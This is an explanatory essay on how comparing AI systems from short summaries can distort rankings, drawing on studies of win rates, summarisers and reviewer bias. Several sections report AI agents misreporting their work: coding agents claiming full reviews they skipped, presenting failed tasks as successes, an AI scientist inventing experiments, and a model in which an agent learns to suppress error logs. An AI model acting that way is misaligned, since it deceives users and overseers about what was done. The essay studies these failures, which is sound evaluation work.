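# How judging AI outputs from short summaries can distort which system looks best

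## How a comparison from summaries produces a winner

A computer can score an AI system's work when the task has a checkable answer, such as a sum or a program that must pass a set of tests. A market report or a research proposal has no answer key, so evaluators usually show people several systems' work, ask which they prefer, and rank the systems by how often each is preferred.

A *system* here is an AI model, or a model together with its tools and instructions, and an *output* is one complete piece of its work. Reviewers with a *full view* have the whole output and enough time to read and check it. A *summary view* is any shortened version of the output, such as an abstract, a summary or the opening lines. Using summary views adds a step to the comparison, because a person or another AI model has to shorten the outputs after the systems produce them. Reviewers then choose between the short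 versions without reading the full outputs, and an organiser counts their choices to rank the systems.

Suppose two systems, A and B, each write ten research proposals of about 1,000 words on the same topic. An assistant cuts every proposal down to 100 words. The reviewers see only those twenty summaries, with nothing to show which system wrote which, and have to decide which system writes the better proposals.

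Real studies come close to this. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) compared four methods of generating research directions, with ten ideas from each. Ten paid raters, all with postgraduate degrees, each read four short descriptions, one per method, with the source hidden. Each idea therefore had about one reader.

### Why reviewers get a summary

People judge from summaries mostly to save time. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran roughly the same comparison as ours between A and B, but with full proposals and with human researchers in place of one of the systems. The human proposals averaged about 900 words and the AI proposals nearly 1,200, and the 79 expert reviewers spent an average of 32 minutes on each review. At that pace, one reviewer would need almost eleven hours to review the twenty proposals from A and B. The twenty summaries total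 2,000 words and would take perhaps ten minutes to read.

Larger pieces of work take longer to compare. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, professionals compared complete deliverables. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and grading one comparison took over an hour. With 220 tasks, three outputs per model for each task and three graders per output, evaluating each model required 1,980 comparisons.

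The number of candidates also limits how closely experts can review them. Si and colleagues' idea generator produced 4,000 raw ideas per topic. An expert who spent half an hour on each would need more than a working year, so the team used software to remove near-duplicates, which left about 200 ideas, and an AI ranker to sort those. Si and colleagues note that other groups save money by using fewer expert reviewers, limiting the length and detail of the ideas, or having a language model judge them.

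Some researchers shorten outputs on purpose so that judges assess only part of the work. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared economics papers by humans and by AI, and gave its AI judges only a standardised description of each paper's idea, so poor data or good prose could not affect the verdict on the idea. This is a sensible way to compare ideas, but it would not support a claim about the papers as a whole.

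A summary can also be enough if it contains the deciding fact. In a human review for *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a set of test questions drawn from recorded runs of AI agents, reviewers read summaries of how two courses of action had turned out and said which decision had been better. Of 172 answers, 170 matched the dataset's label, not counting reviewers who had no clear preference. A 100-word summary of a research proposal cannot report outcomes in this way, because nobody has run the experiments yet.

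### Three ways of choosing

The simplest design is a *pairwise choice*, in which a reviewer sees one output from each system side by side and says which is better. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public website described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). A visitor types any request and gets answers from two anonymous models. The visitor then votes for either model, a tie or "both are bad", as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Answers in the early data averaged 269 tokens, around 200 words, so voters can read them in full. For A and B, a pairwise design might match the proposals into ten pairs, or compare every proposal from A with every one from B, which makes 100 pairs.

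In a *pool choice*, reviewers see outputs from several systems together and either pick one or rank them all. The human reviewers in *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) ranked sets of proposals written for the same research question. If a reviewer picks one favourite from twenty summaries, the system behind it wins, and the other nineteen proposals count only as losers. A complete ranking gives much more information. *DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) mentions the common practice of converting a ranking of K outputs into all its possible pairs. Twenty proposals yield 190 pairs, of which 100 set A against B. All 100 come from one person's reading of twenty summaries, so they are not separate opinions.

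The remaining design selects one output from each system before comparing the systems. It uses *best-of-n selection*, which means keeping the highest-scoring of n candidates. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) used this method in *MathArena* to test AI models on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and judged them against one another in a knockout tournament, and human graders marked only the winning proof. For A and B, a reviewer would choose the most promising of ten summaries from each system and then compare the two picks.

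An ordinary pairwise vote can hide this kind of selection. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some companies had tested many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best-scoring one. They counted 27 such versions from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models. Human baselines involve selection too. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, had at least two experts attempt each task and used the best attempt as the standard for AI systems to meet.

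### From choices to a ranking

The simplest summary of the votes is the *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which reviewers prefer a system's output. Calculating it requires a rule for ties. In the study by Patwardhan and colleagues, the most successful model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 47.6% against human professionals, a figure that includes both wins and ties.

How reliable a vote is depends partly on whether another reviewer would make the same choice. *Inter-rater agreement* measures this, most simply as the share of cases in which two reviewers comparing the same pair choose the same option. With two options and no ties, reviewers choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured agreement among experienced AI safety researchers judging research proposals, before and after they discussed their disagreements in pairs.

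| Who judged | What they read | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Arena voters and experts (Chiang and colleagues) | Chat answers | 73–83% |
| Two experts (Chiang and colleagues) | The same answers, with fact-checking | 79–90% |
| Professionals (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Work deliverables | 71% |
| Language-technology researchers (Si and colleagues) | Research proposals | 56% |
| AI safety researchers, before discussion (Baig and colleagues) | Research proposals | 53% |
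| The same researchers after discussion, strongly confident judgements only (Baig and colleagues) | Research proposals | 68% |

The studies calculate agreement in different ways, so small gaps in the table mean little. The drop in agreement from chat answers to research proposals is probably real. Proposals describe work that nobody has done, and experts differ over whether it would succeed. Haste may also contribute. Baig and colleagues allowed 90 minutes for fifteen proposals, and some disagreements arose because a researcher had misread the text. All these reviewers saw whole outputs, so the figures describe agreement in choosing between outputs but don't show the effect of shortening them.

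A ranking can be reliable even when agreement between reviewers is low. In *TasteBench* (2026), a paper on food tasting, untrained tasters barely agreed, scoring 0.077 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Yet when the researchers split the panel in half and compared the two average rankings, the reliability was 0.825. Averaging cancels errors that differ from one person to the next, but not errors that all reviewers share because they read the same misleading summary. Detecting a shared error requires comparing the summary verdicts with a *reference judgement*, which is either a careful verdict from the full view or a measured outcome.

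Win rates have another weakness when there are more than two systems, because they ignore how strong each system's opponents are. Suppose system X is compared with Y 100 times and wins 60, while Y is compared with a weak system Z 300 times and wins 210. X and Z are never compared. Y's win rate is 250 out of 400, or 62.5%, and X's is 60%, so Y ranks first even though it lost most of its comparisons with X.

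The *Bradley–Terry model*, which Chatbot Arena adopted for its rankings, corrects for this. It gives every system a strength, ξ, and makes the chance of a win depend on the difference between two strengths:

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_Y − ξ_X))

The formula gives two equally strong systems a 50% chance each of winning. Only differences in strength matter, so we can set Z's strength to 0. Y beat Z in 70% of their meetings, so ξ_Y is ln(210/90), or about 0.847. X beat Y in 60% of theirs, so ξ_X is higher than ξ_Y by ln(60/40), or about 0.405, which makes it roughly 1.25. X now ranks first, and the formula predicts that it would beat Z 78% of the time.

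That prediction about a match that was never held depends on assumptions that Singh and colleagues list: the comparisons must be an unbiased sample, preferences must carry over from one pair to the next (if X beats Y and Y beats Z, X should beat Z), and a chain of matches must connect every system to every other. The estimated strengths are also imprecise. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model in the Arena, the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

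The formula uses the votes without adjusting for what reviewers read. If they voted on 100-word summaries, ξ measures how well a system's proposals do as 100-word summaries.

### What the ranking should estimate

A ranking estimates a *target quantity* (statisticians call it the estimand), and its makers need to state what that quantity is. Suppose careful full-view scoring, out of ten, would give all of A's proposals a 6, and would give B nine 5s and one 9. A has the higher average, 6 to 5.4, and would win nine out of ten random pairings. B has the best proposal, 9 to 6, and would win a pool choice by reviewers who could spot the 9. A laboratory that can fund one project and can recognise a good one should want B, while someone who asks once and uses whatever comes back is better off with A. More votes wouldn't settle which of them is right, because they are asking different questions.

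*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) shows how much such choices change published results. On tau2-bench, a test of AI agents, counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds raises scores by 17.7 to 20.4 percentage points over a single attempt. On AgentRewardBench, the top agent is Claude 3.7 Sonnet if experts decide what counts as success, and GPT-4o if a small AI judge decides. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects similar cases. One model reached medal standard in 16.9% of its attempts at data-science competitions, but in 34.1% of competitions when any of eight attempts could count. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues want comparisons of research ideas to report how many candidates each side generated and how it selected among them. For example, in the study by Si and colleagues, the AI entries were the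 top-ranked of thousands of generated ideas, while each human researcher wrote one.

A competition's automatic grader always finds the best of n outputs, but a reviewer or an AI judge choosing among them may miss it. The leading model in the olympiad test scored 38% with proofs it selected itself. One of the graders looked through a sample of the proofs before selection and guessed that scores would have fallen below 10% without it. Balunovic and colleagues add that some rejected proofs seemed more coherent than the chosen ones but contained more factual errors. Someone choosing from summaries has less information than someone reading the full outputs.

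The target also includes the mix of tasks and opponents. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) aims to estimate each model's true mean score, as distinct from its average on the tasks in the test. Chiang and colleagues show voters some pairs of models more often than others, then reweight the votes so that the ranking reflects an even mix of pairs. According to *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), the order of models on the same site changes considerably from one category of request to another, with mathematics among the larger shifts.

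### Where error can enter

Even when the target is fixed, errors can enter at every stage. A summary loses content, and it may lose more of A's than of B's. Reviewers have to guess at what they cannot see, and length, wording or polish may influence their guesses. Choosing the top scorer out of several tends to select one whose score is too high. This inflation can differ between systems, sometimes by enough to put the weaker one first. The final count may also be too small to support the ranking. Among the top ten entries on SWE-bench, a programming test, Huang found that the data supported a stable winner in five of the 45 possible pairings.

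## What a summary leaves out

When a 1,000-word proposal is cut to 100 words, what gets left out depends on how it is cut. An organiser can show reviewers the opening lines, ask each system to summarise its own work, have one AI model summarise everything, or pay a person to do it. All four methods lose detail, but they distort a ranking most when they leave out different things for different systems.

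### Noise and shift

Suppose a reviewer would give an output a score of q after a full view. The score from its summary is

s = q + b + e

The term e is *summary noise*, an error that varies at random from one summary to the next, with standard deviation σ_e. A summariser adds noise if it happens to drop the best detail from one proposal and the worst from another. The term b is *summary shift*, an error that all of one system's summaries share. If B's summaries always leave out the weak point of the plan, b is positive for B.

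Suppose a reviewer compares one proposal from each system, where the full view would give A's a 6 and B's a 5.5, and σ_e is 1. If normally distributed noise is the only source of error, A's proposal looks better 64% of the time, and the reviewer picks the wrong one the other 36%. More comparisons fix this, since over 100 such pairs A's average summary score would almost certainly be higher.

Now suppose B has a shift of one point. Its proposal looks like a 6.5 on average and wins 64% of the time, so even a single comparison favours the weaker proposal. A hundred comparisons would make the wrong answer almost certain. If A had the same shift, it would again win 64% of the time. A method that makes every system look a point better therefore doesn't change the ranking, but one that does so only for B can reverse it.

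### The opening lines

Showing only the first 100 words takes no extra effort and adds no new mistakes, because the words are the system's own. It also removes most of what a reviewer would need to check the work, including the method, the caveats and anything that went wrong. How much this hurts a system depends on how it orders its writing. If system A starts with background and system B starts with its idea and expected result, the cut shows B's best material and hides A's. This shifts the comparison in B's favor, even though neither system has written anything false.

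The evidence on opening lines is indirect. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), on an AI system that extends published machine-learning papers, reports that some of the system's papers described extra experiments it had never run, despite an explicit instruction not to invent any. These invented experiments often appeared in the analysis or in *ablations*, tests that remove one part of a method to see what it contributed. They did not appear in the main results, where readers notice errors more easily. A reviewer who read only the opening lines would miss them, which would favour whichever system invented more.

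### A summary by the system itself

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, usually finish with a message describing what they did. Researchers can compare these reports with logs of the agents' actions, so there is plenty of evidence on how accurate the reports are. That evidence covers only the step from the work to the summary, and most of it concerns programming.

Much of the loss is omission. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is inevitable, since a complete report would be as long as the log. But the share of actions left out was only about 1.6 percentage points higher when developers later had to change the agent's code,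 so a reader can't tell from a sparse report whether the session went well. The reports also drifted towards the agent's original plan when the agent had departed from it, so detours and failed attempts are probably among the details readers are least likely to learn.

Closing reports also contain false claims. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports against the session records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). Of 339 claims they classified from cases where an agent had backed down after a user's challenge, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the code to the wrong branch. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent confirmed that ten out of ten tasks were complete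 and the developer immediately hit an error caused by a missing database column. Yang and colleagues used the same public collection of sessions as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich. The developers in it had volunteered their logs, so rates may differ elsewhere.

Inaccurate reports can change a ranking because some systems report their work less accurately than others. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and recorded which files each agent read. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even so, 68% of the 1,140 runs missed at least one file. In 80% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. The table shows six of the models, with 100 runs each.

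| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 |

Claude Opus 5 missed files in 61 runs and GPT-5.6-sol in 59, but Opus 5 reported this in 25 runs and GPT-5.6-sol in only 3. Someone who judged thoroughness from the closing reports would conclude that GPT-5.6-sol nearly always finished the job and that Opus 5 often didn't. This summary shift puts the system that reports its omissions more often at a disadvantage.

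Smyth and colleagues planted defects for the agents to find. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for runs that opened every file. The researchers made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so the overall rates are not typical of everyday use. The differences between models are more informative, since all six faced the same jobs.

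Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that in simulated customer service, the share of failed tasks that an agent presented as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. If each model failed 20 of 100 tasks, GPT-5.2 would present about 3 of its failures as successes in its closing messages, and Qwen about 16. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the outcome, the rate across all models was only 3%, though Advani warns that other differences between the tasks may explain the lower rate.

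An agent's own test results can mislead in the same way. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built other agents on request and could test them on two sample cases. The agents they built whose final score on the samples was at least 90 out of 100 averaged 9.9 on cases the builder had not seen.

Research papers by AI agents have similar faults, which any summary can inherit. *Into the Unknown* (2026) had nine agents each write a paper on each of fifteen open scientific problems. Fifteen of the 135 papers misreported baseline results, meaning the scores of the existing methods used for comparison. Twelve of those fifteen came from three open-weight models (models that anyone can download), which misreported baselines in 27% of their papers, compared with 3% for the other agents. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) then tried to trace 256 numerical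 claims from 18 of the papers to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. Such a number looks normal in an abstract, and searching the files for it would seem to confirm it.

In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents began with marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results. A system that did this consistently could look worse in a short summary than a rival that kept its claims.

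### Spin and its effect on readers

None of these studies tested whether a favourable summary changes a reader's verdict. The best experiment on that comes from medicine, where *spin* means reporting that makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results show. For *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, Boutron and colleagues (2014) selected published cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant but whose abstracts had spin in the conclusion, and wrote a second version of each abstract without the spin. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract each, 150 with spin and 150 without. The clinicians had published or run trials or reviewed grant applications, and did not know what the study was testing.

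On a scale from 0 to 10, clinicians who read spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). Their interest in reading the full article was also 0.77 points higher, which would matter if reviewers used summaries to decide what to read in full. But they rated the trials with spin 0.59 points less rigorous, and their ratings of the study's importance did not differ significantly.

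The 0.71-point effect is modest, and its confidence interval nearly reaches zero. The interval's width implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.8. With that much variation, a clinician who read an abstract with spin would give a higher rating than one who read the plain version about 57% of the time. If only one of two equally good systems wrote with spin, it would receive higher ratings on average. Reviewers who saw both versions side by side might be more or less easily swayed.

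Boutron's later trials, in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news stories*, found larger effects among patients and caregivers. Spin raised their ratings of a treatment's benefit by 1.7, 1.8 and 2.3 points. For the 2.3-point increase, the same calculation gives 74% instead of 57%. Both the readers and the texts differed from those in the first trial, so expertise may not fully explain the difference.

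### One summariser for every system

If the same AI model summarises all the outputs, with the same instructions and word limit, the systems no longer control how their work appears, but the summariser introduces its own errors. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. They called a conclusion generalised if it applied to a whole category without specifying how many of its members, described a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

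For example, one abstract reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but did not affect body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. So did 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries of them, 46 of DeepSeek's, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of LLaMA 3.3's. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made most of them generalise more, and DeepSeek's count rose to 87. Setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, to zero instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. Some of the generalisations are minor, since a switch of tense alone may not mislead anyone. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better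 or worse.

This error doesn't necessarily cancel out when the same model summarises both systems, because a summary can only drop caveats that the original text contains. Peters and Chin-Yee also used 100 abstracts from general science journals, and their counts imply that 88 of these already had generalised conclusions. In GPT-4 Turbo's summaries, the number with generalised conclusions rose from 20 to 50 for the medical texts, but only from 88 to 91 for the science abstracts. If A writes like the medical journals and B like the science ones, the summariser makes A sound much bolder and hardly changes B. This might help or hurt A, depending on how reviewers treat caution, but either way they can no longer see how much more careful A was.

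There is still a good argument for summarising all outputs in the same way. Full outputs contain padding and distractions, and some systems write more, as the AI did in the study by Si and colleagues. A good summariser can bring the outputs to the same length and keep their substance.

In *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments*, Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to shorten documents to 80 or 120 tokens, then had AI judges rate how relevant the full and shortened versions were to search queries. With GPT-4o as the judge, ratings from summaries ranked search systems about as reliably as ratings from full documents. Using summaries also often brought the systems' scores closer to those from human ratings, perhaps because the summaries removed distracting context. A smaller judge, Llama-3.1-8B, was erratic. On one collection, it marked 54% of the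 full documents as irrelevant, but 30% of the 80-token summaries and 63% of the 120-token ones.

Search results are easier to judge from summaries than research proposals are. The search systems had not written the documents, so the summariser could not favour one system's style of writing. The gist of a page is also usually enough to show whether it is relevant, whereas the quality of a research proposal may depend on a single control condition. To work as well for A and B, a common summariser would have to read the whole output, not just the system's own account of it. It would also have to keep the details that determine whether the work is good, including caveats and failures, and the judges would need the skill to use them.

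### A summary by a person

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five collections of documents. Human raters ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. They found the human summaries more informative and more faithful to the source, but rated those by GPT-5.4 and Claude as more coherent. Reviewers who see only the summary can judge its coherence but cannot check its faithfulness.

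Human summarisers can also be better at keeping caveats. Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of medical articles with expert summaries of the same articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The AI summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion.

People also wrote the abstracts with spin in Boutron's first trial, but they were describing their own research. An outsider has less reason to promote the work, though each writer has habits, such as always or never mentioning the sample size. If one writer summarises all of A's proposals and another all of B's, those habits create a systematic difference between the two systems. Giving each of several writers a random mix of both makes the habits add noise instead. Someone also has to read about 20,000 words to write the twenty summaries, so the method saves time only if several reviewers use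 them.

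## How reviewers judge what they have not seen

A reviewer who reads a 100-word summary of a 1,000-word proposal must still judge the whole proposal, so they have to guess what the rest is like. If the summary mentions no weakness, one reviewer may assume the plan is sound, while another suspects that the summary left one out. These guesses can decide a ranking when one system's summary mentions weaknesses and the other's doesn't.

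### A model of the guess

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out the mathematics of such guesses in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In this method, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a model to produce more of what those people prefer. Earlier theory assumed that the people see everything the AI does. Lang and colleagues asked what happens when people see only part of it, such as a log file. Anyone who judges from a summary also sees only part of what the AI did.

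Let w stand for everything a system did to produce an output, and G(w) for the score it deserves after a full view (the q of the previous section). The reviewer sees only an observation, o, which could be a log or a summary. From o the reviewer forms a belief, B(w | o), which assigns a probability to each thing the system might have done. The reviewer then values the observation at the average score of those possibilities, weighted by their probabilities:

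V(o) = Σ B(w | o) × G(w)

For example, a reviewer might think there is a 90% chance that the proposal behind a summary deserves an 8 and a 10% chance that it deserves a 3. The summary is then worth 7.5 to that reviewer. When two observations, o and o′, compete, the chance that the reviewer picks o is

P(o preferred to o′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[V(o) − V(o′)]))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the value of a summary in place of the strength of a system. β sets how consistent the reviewer is. When β is close to zero, the choice is nearly random, and when it is large, the reviewer almost always picks the summary with the higher value. An output's actual quality affects the choice only through what the reviewer sees, so two outputs with identical summaries have the same chance of winning, even if one is excellent and the other is useless.

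Lang and colleagues write G_obs(w) for the score that an output appears to deserve. If w always leads to the same observation, G_obs(w) is simply V(o). If the same work could lead to several different summaries, G_obs(w) is the average of their values. Comparing the apparent score with the deserved one gives two kinds of error:

Overestimation error: E⁺(w) = max(0, G_obs(w) − G(w))

Underestimation error: E⁻(w) = max(0, G(w) − G_obs(w))

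An output that deserves a 6 but looks like an 8 has an overestimation error of 2 and an underestimation error of 0. Averaging these errors over all of a system's outputs gives its average overestimation, Ē⁺, and average underestimation, Ē⁻. A system can have both, because reviewers may overrate some of its outputs and underrate others.

Lang and colleagues assume that reviewers calculate expected values, and they list this as a limitation because real reviewers don't. People tend to form beliefs about a few features of a piece of work and rarely consider every way it could have come about. Lang and colleagues call their assumption optimistic because they expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

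### An installation that failed quietly

In their main example, an AI agent has to install software, and the reviewer sees only the log. The agent first installs the drivers for a graphics card. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on the card. If it tries, it can let the installer record any errors or add an instruction that suppresses them. If the log shows the drivers but has no entry for CUDA, either the agent never tried to install it, or the attempt failed and the agent hid the error. The table shows the score each outcome deserves, with a one-point penalty for hiding a failure.

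| What happened after the drivers | What the log shows about CUDA | Deserved score |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Success | 11 |
| Agent stopped | Nothing | 1 |
| Installation failed, error recorded | Error | −4 |
| Installation failed, error suppressed | Nothing | −5 |

Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a log with no entry for CUDA omits a failure. That log is worth −2, halfway between 1 and −5. A recorded error is worth −4, so the reviewer rates an unrecorded failure above a recorded one.

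If the installation succeeds half the time, an agent that records its errors deserves 3.5 on average, and the reviewer rates it correctly. An agent that suppresses its errors deserves only 3, but the reviewer rates it at 4.5 on average, which is 1.5 too high. When Lang and colleagues simulated training with these numbers, the agent learned to suppress its errors. Suppression would stop being an advantage only if the reviewer believed that more than five in six logs with suppressed errors conceal a failure.

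Heavy suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers and earn 1 point. A reviewer who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90% values the resulting log at −4.4. If the agent instead attempts the installation and records the outcome, the true value and the reviewer's estimate are both −2.5. Training on this reviewer's choices therefore favours the attempt, which is worth 3.5 points less than stopping but doesn't look dishonest.

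In a companion example, the agent has to install NumPy, a library for the programming language Python, and the installer logs nothing when it succeeds. The installation has a 50% chance of success, and cluttering the log carries a one-point penalty. A reviewer who thinks a missing entry means success more than 30% of the time teaches the agent to skip the installation, while one who puts the figure lower teaches it to fill the log with unwanted detail. Neither reviewer teaches the best behaviour, which is to install NumPy without the extra logging.

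### What the theorem proves

Lang and colleagues name these failures. A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. One policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to another if reviewers overestimate it more on average and it looks better to them, as with the suppressed errors. It shows *overjustification* if reviewers underestimate it less but it is actually worse, as with the hopeless attempt.

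Under their Theorem 4.5, a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a truly best policy that doesn't look best. The theorem assumes that the same actions and results always produce the same observation, and that the reviewer chooses according to the formula above. It also assumes that training has unlimited comparisons, treats them as if the reviewer had seen everything, and finds the policy that looks best.

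Those conditions describe training. Someone who compares two finished systems isn't searching for the policy that looks best, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. But its proof depends on a piece of arithmetic that holds for any system, trained in any way:

average apparent score − average deserved score = Ē⁺ − Ē⁻

This difference is the summary shift, b. If summaries give the weaker of two systems the higher average, reviewers must overestimate its outputs more than the stronger system's, underestimate them less, or both. This can happen even if nobody trained either system on reviewers' votes or meant to mislead anyone.

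Overestimation doesn't always spoil a ranking. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which reviewers overrate the policy that looks best, but it is still the best one available. Reviewers' errors distort a comparison to the extent that they differ between systems.

### When only one system reports its flaws

Suppose an output is worth 10 without a serious flaw and 2 with one. System A's outputs are flawed 30% of the time, and its summaries always mention the flaw. System B's outputs are flawed 50% of the time, and its summaries never mention it. Reviewers think an output has a 10% chance of being flawed when its summary mentions no flaw, so they value such an output at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2, or 9.2.

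| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with a serious flaw | 30% | 50% |
| Flaws reported in the summary | All | None |
| Average deserved score | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| Average apparent score | 7.04 | 9.2 |
| Average overestimation, Ē⁺ | 0 | 3.6 |
| Average underestimation, Ē⁻ | 0.56 | 0.4 |

None of B's summaries mention a flaw, so reviewers give every output from B a 9.2. They give A a 9.2 for the 70% of its outputs that have no flaw and a 2 for the rest, which averages 7.04. Reviewers slightly underrate A because they suspect that its flawless outputs have unmentioned flaws, and they greatly overrate B's flawed outputs, so the better system scores more than two points lower.

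The votes follow the same pattern. If β is 1 and reviewers compare random pairs with a full view, A wins 60% of them. With summaries, no flaw appears in either summary in 70% of the pairs, and each system wins half of these. In the other 30%, a flaw appears in A's summary and B almost always wins. A's win rate drops to 35%.

More suspicious reviewers would still get the ranking wrong. If they thought that half of all silent summaries concealed a flaw, they would value each at 6. B would then score 6, its true value, but A would fall to 4.8. B stays ahead unless reviewers are certain that every silent summary conceals a flaw, in which case both systems score 2. As long as reviewers treat all silent summaries alike, the ranking depends on how often each system reports a flaw, not on how many flaws it conceals.

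Real systems are less extreme than A and B. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 reported its incomplete reviews 41% of the time and GPT-5.6-sol 5% of the time. If A and B reported their flaws at those rates, A would look worth 8.3 and B 9.0, so B would still come first, but by a smaller gap. The example also assumes that each system's summary depends on how often that system reports its own flaws, which may not be true if someone else writes the summary.

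### Whether people allow for what is missing

Economists have an argument that concealment shouldn't work if sellers can prove how good their products are. The seller of the best product will do so, and buyers will then assume that anyone who stays silent has something worse. That gives the seller of the second-best product a reason to prove its quality too, and so on, until only sellers of the worst products stay silent and buyers know that those products are the worst.

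Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this prediction in a laboratory game between senders, who had private information, and receivers, who had to act without it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what the senders had withheld, at least without repeated feedback. The senders seem to have expected this, since their beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly predicted how much they withheld.

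The economic argument is even weaker for AI summaries because it requires proof, and a reviewer with only the summary can't check a system's claim that its work has no serious flaws. Yang and colleagues found false claims in coding agents' reports, which suggests that such assurances are unreliable.

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) helps to explain why people are so trusting. In its experiment, participants estimated the average of six numbers, which a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side of 100 they had guessed, adding some from the other side only if there were fewer than three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start. An accurate estimate could earn them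 up to €18.

In one task the numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90, which average 110. A participant who guessed "above 100" saw the first four. Under the rule, both missing numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70. Averaging the four visible numbers with two 70s gives 110, while averaging the four alone gives 130. The participants' mean answer was 119.4, compared with 109.8 in a control group that saw the same four numbers together with two 70s.

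Enke measured this neglect on a scale from 0, for fully accounting for the missing numbers, to 1, for ignoring them. Participants with missing numbers scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group. The best-fitting score was exactly 0 or 1 for 60% of participants, which suggests that most either fully accounted for the missing numbers or ignored them, although many were inconsistent from one task to the next.

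The arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle, since almost 80% of participants gave the right answer when Enke asked directly what numbers above or below 100 would average. It seems that the missing numbers simply didn't occur to many people. Several variations on the experiment support this explanation:

- When the computer picked the visible numbers at random, so that there was no bias to correct, many participants still ignored the others.
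- When the visible numbers were harder to average, neglect rose by 0.2 to 0.3, even though the missing ones were just as easy to work out.
- A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown cut average neglect from 0.5 to 0.3, and the median from 0.5 to 0.1.

Participants who first practised on six similar tasks, and learned the right answer after each round, showed no less neglect afterwards. In an earlier version of the experiment, Enke let participants see two other people's estimates before finalising their own, but they largely stuck to their original answers.

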